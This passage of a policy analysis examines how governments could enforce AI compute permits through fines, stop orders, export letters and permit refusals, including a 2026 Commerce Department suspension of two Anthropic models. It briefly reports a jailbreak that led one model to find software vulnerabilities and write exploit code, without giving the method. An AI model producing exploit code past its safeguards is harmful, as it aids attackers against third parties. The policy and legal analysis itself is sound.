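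Most of these amounts are small compared with developers' revenue. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue (its current subscription and contract income as a yearly rate) was close to $70 billion, or about $190 million a day. At that rate, 23 minutes of revenue would cover a $3 million fine, and a fine of $1 million a day would take about half a per cent of the company's revenue.

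The EU maximum is much larger. Three per cent of a $70 billion turnover is $2.1 billion, so a one-in-two chance of paying it would deter the example run. However, the law uses turnover in the preceding financial year. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at just over $20 billion in 2025, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not have been much above $600 million. At the same one-in-two chance, the expected cost would be about $300 million. The EU maximum reaches $1 billion only for developers with a turnover of more than $33 billion. Google and Meta easily exceed that, but the maximum for a fast-growing company can be far too low to deter an unauthorised run of the model it is training now.

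### What has the EU done with its powers?

The Commission can fine a company for intentionally or negligently breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, an unofficial copy of the law, lists other grounds, including ignoring a request for information, supplying misleading answers, and refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to examine. The same maximum applies to all of them. This helps enforce a compute threshold, because a company that hides its operation count risks the maximum fine for the false answer alone, even if the Commission can't prove what the model was used for.

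Before the Commission's AI Act enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use them. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) quotes their argument that the system's credibility depends on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances". An official told her that the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

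The AI Office began by requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office sent one group of requests, covering model security, outside testing and monitoring after release, to some of the most advanced developers. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

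In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, also described there, called for the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims about their compute use independently.

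The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so this is only weak evidence that it is unwilling to fine them. It has imposed large fines under other laws. In July it announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. If developers expect such pressure to protect them, they will assume a lower p, and the 3% maximum will deter them less.

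### American fines and the right to a jury

The European Commission can impose a fine by its own decision, which the company can then challenge before the EU's Court of Justice. An American agency may have to go before a jury first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, $300,000 in an in-house proceeding (Justia, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, 2024). The Supreme Court ruled that the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees juries in many civil cases, entitled him to one. The vote was six to three (SCOTUSblog, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy*).

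The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, explains the Court's reasoning. The Court gave most weight to the fact that a civil penalty punishes the offender, because punishment was historically a matter for courts with juries. Securities fraud also closely resembled the kind of fraud that people had long been able to sue over in those courts. The Court recognises an exception for "public rights", which has covered fields such as immigration, foreign commerce and public benefits, but it warned against applying the exception too widely.

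A case against a developer for training without a compute permit doesn't resemble any traditional lawsuit, which helps the agency, but the fine would still be a punishment, so the courts could rule either way. A fine for breaking an export rule on chips may be more likely to fall under the foreign-commerce exception than a fine on an American company that trains a model in the United States.

The Supreme Court has since shown Congress one way to give agencies a role in imposing fines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), decided in June, the Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one because the FCC's orders do not oblige anyone to pay. If a company ignores an order, the Justice Department has five years to sue and must prove the whole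 case to a jury, as if the FCC had found no facts. Until then, the company owes no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings.

A permit agency could use the same procedure, but its fines would deter less than their size suggests. Suppose that in the example there is a 50% chance of detection, an 80% chance that the Justice Department then sues, and an 80% chance that it wins. The probability of paying is

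0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32,

and the minimum fine rises from $1 billion to about $1.56 billion. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may refuse to pay now that they know the orders are not binding. It suggests that Congress could let an agency's own lawyers sue, so that a case would not depend on the Justice Department's priorities. Congress could also let companies choose between an agency hearing and a court. A company that chose the agency would give up its right to a jury.

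Another Supreme Court case could change the rules again. The Department of Labor fined Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, more than $212,000 over foreign workers' living conditions and ordered it to pay nearly $370,000 in back wages. An appeals court relied on *Jarkesy* to rule that a federal court should have heard the case first (Fritze, 2026, *Supreme Court takes up appeal from Trump administration over living conditions*). The justices seemed divided at the hearing on 10 November 2026 (KJZZ, 2026, *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine*). The government's lawyer said that sending every civil penalty to court would be "catastrophic", because agencies lack the resources to bring so many cases and would leave many violations unpunished.

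A decision is likely in mid-2027. If the farm wins on broad grounds, Congress would probably have to send fines for unauthorised training through the courts from the start. Klar points out in *Noncitizen Farm Workers and Visa Enforcement Collide at SCOTUS* that the appeals court did accept that the department could use its own proceedings to bar the farm from the visa programme. An agency may therefore find it easier to withdraw a permit than to impose a fine. The state laws in California and Illinois already require a lawsuit, and the Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts.

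The farm's case also shows that a contested fine can take years to resolve. The violations date from the 2015 harvest, so about twelve years will have passed by the time the Supreme Court rules. An AI developer could train many generations of models in that time.

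## How does an order to stop work, and what happened when the US used one?

A stop order can take effect while the chips are still running, whereas a fine usually comes long after the violation and leaves the developer with the model. American agencies generally follow the same steps to issue a stop order. Officials first make a finding, a written conclusion that the facts justify an order. They then notify the company and give it a chance to "cure", or fix, the problem before the order takes effect. If the problem remains, the agency issues the order. The company can then ask the agency for a hearing, and later ask a court to set the order aside. If the company ignores the order, the government has to sue.

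These steps protect companies against mistaken or abusive orders, but they take time, and the example run in the earlier sections lasts only 96 days. An emergency procedure lets the agency act first and provide some of the protections afterwards. Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, shows in detail how this could work for AI.

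### What the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill would license auditors, called independent verification organisations, to assess how well the largest developers control catastrophic risks. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to these outside reviews. The bill would not create a compute permit, because none of these duties requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. It would probably also stop states from requiring permission, because it bars new state obligations on developers in several areas, including one that covers approval as a condition of training.

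The bill is still a proposal. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, who helped write it. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict. The current bill lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

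Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Separate training and deployment permits could miss internal use. The Secretary could stop all work on the model, or only bar certain users, purposes or ways of accessing it. An order could also allow work to continue if a particular safeguard is in place.

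The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same minimum harm as in New York's law. In that incident, the model would have to help someone with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. "Imminent" means present or impending.

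A company that trains a harmless model without a permit would not meet this test. A compute permit law would therefore need its own stop order, based on the missing permit alone. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

A stop order would bind the developer, its affiliates and its successors, so a company could not avoid it by moving the project to a subsidiary. It would also bind anyone else who knows about the order and takes part with the developer in the suspended activity. A cloud company that received a copy of the order and kept renting out chips for the suspended run could therefore be bound, although section 8 does not mention cloud companies.

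The developer could not get around the order by altering the model, because the order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions, as well as later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Covering a new, unrelated model would require a new order or an amendment.

The definitions leave some doubt about unfinished runs. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the example run would pass that figure only at the very end. The developer could argue that its half-trained model is not yet a frontier model, but the government could reply that the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started to train one. A permit law could avoid this dispute by covering any run that the developer intends to take past the threshold, as New York's law does.

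### From provisional order to final order

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to respond and to cure the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary could issue the order at once, but would have to explain the decision in writing and offer the chance to cure soon afterwards. The order takes effect when the department formally delivers it. The deadlines then run as follows:

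| Days after delivery | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Latest day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy, if the department delivers the order on the day of issue |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest decision, if the developer made its request on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
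| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

If the developer asks for a hearing immediately, the Secretary has to decide within 30 days, and the provisional order lapses a week after the decision. At the hearing, the department must share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. That is not a demanding standard, and the Secretary or an official chosen by the Secretary judges the case.

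To issue a final order, the Secretary must make the full finding and set out the facts and reasons in writing. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, it must apply them and attach the results. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, by making a new finding based on the facts at that date. One provisional order and one final order could together stop a developer for 135 days, longer than the whole example run.

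The developer can end the order sooner by removing the danger. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would be enough. If the developer applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to answer. If a provisional order expires with nothing fixed and the Secretary has not issued a final order, the Secretary can't simply issue another provisional order on the same facts.

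### What if the company refuses?

If a developer ignored a stop order from the Commerce Department, the Attorney General would have to sue in the federal district court in Washington for an injunction, which is a court's own order to comply. Lawyers say that a stop order is not "self-executing", meaning that it does not by itself allow the department to send officers into a data centre and disconnect the machines. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and a judge can impose fines that grow until it obeys and can jail managers who refuse.

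Someone who wants an injunction normally has to show that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm and that money could not make up for it. Section 8 removes this requirement. If the government proves that the developer has violated the order or is about to, the court must order the developer to comply. The developer cannot argue in that case that a final order was wrong and has to challenge the order separately.

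The court could also impose a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The government would have to seek these penalties in court too, which should avoid the jury problem in *Jarkesy*. A developer close to finishing a valuable run might still prefer to pay, as in the previous section's example. The criminal penalties are harder to treat as a business expense, because managers could face them as well as the company. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs someone else to, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

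### *Sackett v. EPA* and the right to challenge an order

An illegal training run may finish if courts review a stop order before the company has to obey it, but an official can do great damage with a mistaken order if the review comes much later. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Sackett v. EPA* (2012).

Michael and Chantell Sackett had begun filling in a small plot in Idaho to build a house. In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the plot contained a protected wetland and ordered them to restore the land. EPA refused them a hearing and argued that they could not challenge the order in court until the agency sued them. By the government's count, they risked fines of up to $75,000 for each day they disobeyed. EPA needed a court to enforce the order, but the threat of fines could make people comply without EPA ever having to prove its case.

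The Court ruled unanimously that the Sacketts could challenge the order straight away. The government had warned that agencies would use such orders less if people could challenge them in court. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that this might be true but wrote that efficiency did not override the general right to judicial review in the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. In 2023, more than 15 years after the order, the Court decided the underlying dispute in the couple's favour.

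The 2012 ruling rested on a statute, and the Court did not decide whether the Constitution also required early review. Congress can therefore restrict review in a new law if it does so clearly. The FRONTIER Act would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except for claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. During those 45 days, a developer that thinks the order is mistaken would have to obey it or risk fines of up to $450 million and prison for its managers.

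After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within 10 days. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The judge would decide whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, but would not reassess how dangerous the model is.

Under the bill, if the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse and never issues a final one, no court can examine whether the evidence justified it. An official could therefore keep a model off the market for six weeks on weak evidence, though only once on the same facts. That may be acceptable if it lets the government stop a dangerous training run quickly, but six weeks is a long time to keep a commercial product from millions of users.

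### The June 2026 action against Anthropic

Six weeks before Obernolte introduced his bill, the Commerce Department forced two models offline without any such procedure. They were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic, an American AI developer, had released on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

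Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

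The government then used export law. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department can use such a letter to tell a single company privately that a certain transaction needs a licence, without first publishing a general rule. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use them to control AI models and access to those models.

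According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to have a licence, "until further notice", to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere. This included "deemed exports", which occur when a company gives a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could apply for a licence and carry on if it received one, but in practice the requirement worked as a stop order from the moment the letter arrived.

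The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover. Its other models stayed available.

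The government eased the restrictions in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the permission also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The suspension had lasted 18 days, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

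In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's closing letter also recorded a promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

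The FRONTIER Act would have required much more of the department:

| Step | Section 8 of the bill | The letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Imminent catastrophic risk, in writing | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| Chance to cure | Before the order, or promptly after it | A reported informal request to pause, then immediate effect |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | "Until further notice"; 18 days in practice |
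| Hearing | Decision within 30 days of a request | No fixed timetable; private talks |
| Publication | Final orders public, with redactions | Private letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June |

An 18-day suspension would have fallen within the bill's 45-day provisional period. Anthropic would have received a written explanation and a right to a hearing, but probably no court review before the order ended.

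### Which existing laws could support a stop order?

The department's main authority for the letter was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog places the letter under Part 744 of the department's export regulations, which covers dangerous uses and users. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked the department to confirm the exact provision. They suggested a rule that allows individual notices where there is a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

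That rule would match the reason Lutnick gave. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The members of Congress also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public before treating the models as an emerging technology subject to control. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agency had conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

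The Harvard Law Review essay raises a more basic doubt about whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user's question. The chips and the model's parameters stay where they are, and only the answer crosses the border. If a court decided this is not an export, the department could not use the same law to cut off ordinary chatbot users.

The department withdrew the letter before any court could rule on it, and Anthropic would have struggled to get a quick ruling. Export law exempts the department from the review provisions that helped the Sacketts, so the company would have had to argue that the letter exceeded the department's powers or violated the Constitution. In the meantime, its managers would have risked up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully broke export law, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act.

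LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, looked for powers like these. It concluded that existing law could not support a complete licensing system, but that parts of it could help:

- The Defense Production Act lets the President demand information from industry and give certain contracts priority. LawAI thinks the government could in theory order developers to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, or reserve chips for companies that meet its conditions. It considers such an aggressive use unlikely. Congress renewed the act in 2019 for only six years, so an order now would depend on a later renewal.
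- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. It is a poor fit for an American company that trains a model at home for its own use.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with users' pictures, because the company had misled those users. A developer that lied to the public about its safety measures might face a similar case, but failing to ask for permission is not in itself deceptive.

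The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the government power over training, but nobody has used it to stop a training run. Export law is better tested, but LawAI points out that it generally does not apply to software that anyone can freely download. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's parameters, the letter would have come too late to keep foreigners from getting the model.

### Was it licensing without a statute?

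Critics from several sides called the June action a licensing system that Congress had never approved. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called this version arbitrary because it came after release and followed no agreed test or threshold. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, emphasised the secrecy, which could, for example, let an administration approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's without giving reasons. Some critics suspected a political motive because the government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military contracts.

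The government's case is that waiting for Congress to pass a law would have been reckless if a jailbreak could give foreign intelligence services the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

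Anthropic also disputed the danger. In its tests, several less capable models, including some from other companies, found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's report said Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested could also produce the one demonstration of how to exploit them. If these results are right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 became unavailable. But these were the company's own tests, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which side judged the risk better. Under section 8, a final order would have put at least some of that evidence on the public record.

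Whether this counts as licensing depends on whether one considers only the letter or also other events that summer. The letter required only one company to get a licence, for two models. But on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the model the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress sees this as the practical equivalent of licensing, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI objected to making the process permanent, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Lutnick encouraged the comparison with licensing by saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

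The think tank also says the letter contradicts the executive order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier. The clause the think tank quotes says only that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing, which does not stop the department from using its powers under other laws. The letter went against the administration's announced policy, but the clause alone did not make it illegal.

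The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this from happening again. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge in court any other order made on that ground. But a future Secretary might argue that diversion to foreign military intelligence is a different ground and send the same letter.

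Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has proposed a separate bill on shutting down AI models. According to Mandiner, a Hungarian magazine, it would require companies to report AI incidents and failures to the government and to have a formal plan for responding to them, with measures ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Lieu said it was embarrassing that the Commerce Department had needed an export law to keep Mythos and Fable from the public. His bill may be the AI Kill Switch Act that the Center for American Progress mentions. Congress does not appear to have enacted it, and it too will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it isn't enacted by then.

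### Stopping a deployment and stopping a training run

The June action shows that a government can take a widely used model offline within hours without physical access to the machines running it. Anthropic ran Fable 5 through its own services and those of large American cloud companies, so it could switch off everyone's access centrally. It also had a lot to lose by disobeying. Ghaffary and Eastland report that investors had valued the company at $965 billion and that it had filed for a stock market listing on 1 June. A small company abroad with few assets in the United States would have had less to lose.

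The government could also see that Anthropic had complied, because customers around the world lost access the same evening. Compliance inside the company was harder to check, because the letter barred foreign employees but not American employees from using the models, and outsiders could not easily tell which employees were still using them.

The case provides almost no evidence about stopping training. The letter named two finished models and restricted who could receive them. It did not prevent Anthropic from training another model with American staff in an American data centre. To halt such a run, an agency would need a law that covers development, as section 8 does, and would have to solve practical problems that did not arise in June.

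The regulator would have to check job logs, install meters or send inspectors to confirm that a training run has stopped, because customers can't see this the way they can see that a chatbot is gone. Electricity use alone might not show whether training has stopped. A developer that has paid for 30,000 chips will want to use them for something else during the suspension, since leaving them idle costs about $1.4 million a day at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, or $65 million over a 45-day provisional order. If the order allows the developer to serve customers on the same chips, the site could draw nearly as much power as before.

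A training run is easier to resume than many industrial processes. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model (checkpoints) so that a hardware failure does not ruin months of work. A company that obeys a stop order can continue from the latest checkpoint once the regulator lifts the order. If the order was a mistake, the company loses time and rent but keeps the model. Checkpoints also make evasion easier, because an engineer could move one to another data centre and continue the run there while the original site stands idle. To enforce the order, the regulator would have to know where the copies are and keep watching for training elsewhere until the order ends.

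## What can refusing, suspending or cancelling a permit achieve?

A regulator can refuse or withdraw a permit without going near the machines, because the decision changes only what the developer may lawfully do next. How much it hurts depends on how badly the developer needs that permission. The law distinguishes several such decisions:

| Decision | Developer's position beforehand | Effect | What the developer can do next |
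|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Application pending | The activity stays illegal | Fix the problem and reapply |
| Cancellation | Application pending | The agency closes the file without judging the model | Start again with a new application |
| Suspension | Holds a permit | The developer must stop but keeps the permit | Meet the agency's conditions and resume |
| Revocation | Holds a permit | The permit ends | Apply for a new one |
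| Bar on applications | Any | The agency accepts no applications for a set period | Wait |

An agency usually finds it easier to refuse a permit than to suspend or revoke one. A refusal leaves the developer where it was, with no right to train until it persuades the agency. Suspension and revocation take away something the developer already holds, and American law protects permit holders more than applicants.

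Cancelling an application is a suitable penalty for a developer that breaks the rules while it waits for a decision. Suppose a company has applied to release one model, and the agency discovers on day 80 of a 90-day review that it has secretly trained another. If the agency cancels the application, the company loses those 80 days. If it expected the model under review to earn $5 million a day in profit, the delay costs it $400 million. It loses nothing more if it can reapply the next morning, so a larger penalty would require a bar on new applications. The bar would have to cover subsidiaries and anyone who buys the project, or the company could apply under another name.

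The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has a similar power. Since 1991 its policy has allowed it to stop reviewing a company's pending applications if the company has submitted false data. In 2009 it did this to Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker, for applications that relied on data from one of its factories. American agencies may impose only the sanctions that a statute authorises, so an AI agency could not simply copy this policy. A permit law should list cancellation and bars by name.

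### What the developer stands to lose

The earlier test for fines can include this loss. If V is the profit that a developer expects from the permitted work it would lose, the sanctions deter it when

p × (F + V) > G

where p, F and G are the chance of enforcement, the fine and the gain, as before. Take the same unauthorised run, worth $500 million, and the same 50% chance of enforcement. The penalty this time is a two-year bar, with no fine:

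| Developer | Permitted profit lost over two years | Expected cost of the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Large company that earns $1 billion from a new model every six months | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Start-up with one model awaiting approval | $800 million | $400 million |
| Company that never intended to apply | $0 | $0 |

The bar easily deters the large company. It almost deters the start-up, and adding a fine that took the start-up's last $200 million would raise the expected cost to $500 million, which equals the gain. The bar has an advantage over fines alone because a company can lose future profits far larger than its present assets. The third company loses nothing, however long the bar lasts.

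A company that applies for permits can also stop caring about them. It may be close to bankruptcy, or its founders may believe the model they are training will put them so far ahead that they will never need another permit. The second case is more worrying, because a developer who believes this is probably building something very powerful.

The regulator also has to be willing to use the sanction. Revoking the deployment permit for a popular model would cut off hospitals, businesses and perhaps government departments that had done nothing wrong, so a large developer might reasonably expect the regulator to back down. The regulator could more believably threaten to withhold permission for the developer's next training run, which would leave its existing models available.

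### Notice and a second chance under US law

Section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, sets the general American rule on withdrawing a licence. The act counts almost any form of agency permission as a licence, so a compute permit would qualify. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify this. It must also give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law, or to start complying.

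This gives the developer a second chance. If it has skipped two of the monthly safety tests required by its permit, it can carry them out and probably keep the permit. But if the agency allows 30 days for this, almost a third of the 96-day example run goes by in the meantime.

The first of section 558(c)'s two exceptions is for wilful violations. A developer with permission for 2 × 10^26 FLOP that knowingly continues to 4 × 10^26 has acted wilfully, while one that miscounted may not have. Courts disagree about how careless a licence holder must be before its conduct counts as wilful. A permit law could avoid some of these arguments by requiring a senior manager to sign a statement of the compute limit before the run begins.

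The second exception applies when "public health, interest, or safety" requires faster action. It would suit a case where thieves were copying the model from a badly secured data centre, but it would hardly suit a late report. Congress can also write a separate emergency procedure, like the one for stop orders in the FRONTIER Act.

Courts give an agency considerable freedom to choose the penalty if it follows the procedure. The Department of Agriculture had warned a livestock market several times before suspending it for 20 days because its staff repeatedly recorded animals as lighter than they were. An appeals court struck out the suspension as too harsh, but the Supreme Court restored it in *Butz v. Glover Livestock Commission Co.* (1973).

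Section 558(c) could also allow a developer to keep training after its permit's end date. If a licence covers a continuing activity and its holder applies in time for a renewal, the licence stays in force until the agency decides. A developer whose training permit expires on day 60 could apply on day 50 to extend it and argue that it may carry on training while the agency considers the request. It might then finish before the agency answers. A permit that limits total operations would be safer than one that only sets an end date, because the developer would still have to stop at the old limit even if the old permit remained in force.

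Applicants have no right to a second chance before a refusal, though section 558(c) requires the agency to decide within a reasonable time. A refused applicant can normally challenge the final decision in court, but even if the applicant wins, the court will usually send the application back to the agency rather than grant the permit. A developer in a hurry therefore gains little from suing.

### Clinical holds on drug trials

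The FDA can stop a company from testing a drug long before the drug is ready to sell. A company that wants to test a new drug on people first sends the agency its trial plan and earlier safety data. It may begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay a planned trial or suspend one already under way. The grounds include an unreasonable risk to the volunteers and too little information to judge the risk. Officials can give the order by telephone and send their written reasons within 30 days. The company cannot resume the trial until the FDA agrees.

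Companies have a strong reason to obey. They cannot sell the drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, which requires trial results the agency will accept. A company that continued in secret would spend money on results it could not use. It would also need doctors and hospitals to risk their careers and licences by taking part.

A hold on AI training would work similarly if the developer later needed a deployment permit from the same agency, which could refuse to consider any model whose training had continued during a hold. But a drug company earns nothing from a drug it cannot sell, whereas an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write software or help design its next model. The threat of refusal would therefore be much weaker unless the law also required permission for internal use.

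*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models in stages, describes how the FDA gained its powers. In 1937 more than 100 people died after an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze. Nobody had tested the medicine for toxicity. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required trials of safety and effectiveness.

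The 1962 law also required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug. Until then, they could sell it if the agency had not objected in time. Legislators writing a compute permit law would have to choose between the same two rules. An understaffed agency will let dangerous models through if silence counts as permission, but it could hold up harmless models for months if developers have to wait for an answer.

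### Approval in stages

*Certified Safe* takes most of its design from the way the Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. The process would apply to any model that a developer plans to train with more compute than some large threshold, which the proposal leaves for later. It has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will grow, and agrees to safety and security measures that the regulator can verify.
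2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a "certification basis". This lists each requirement that the model must meet before deployment. The developer plans an experiment for each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets out the lawful uses, along with instructions for keeping the model safe after release.

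The regulator can refuse permission at the first stage or the last. A developer that is refused a training authorisation has lost little except planning time. At the price assumed earlier of $2 per chip per hour, a developer that is refused permission at the last stage has spent about $138 million on chips for the example run and has no product. The risk of that loss gives every developer that wants to sell its model a reason to cooperate during training. But the regulator will face strong pressure to approve a finished model. Agreeing the requirements before the results are known should make that pressure easier to resist.

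The scheme depends on tests that can show whether a model is safe, and *Certified Safe* lists the lack of reliable experiments among its main difficulties. Aircraft regulators can measure whether a wing bends too far, but nobody has an equally dependable way to show that a model will not help someone make a weapon. A developer could also deploy a model internally without permission, so the proposal calls for better tracking of compute and stronger protection for whistle-blowers.

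### A federal power to block releases

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have let the government block the release of a model without requiring developers to get permission to train it. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. The bill is still useful because it sets out in detail the procedure for blocking a release.

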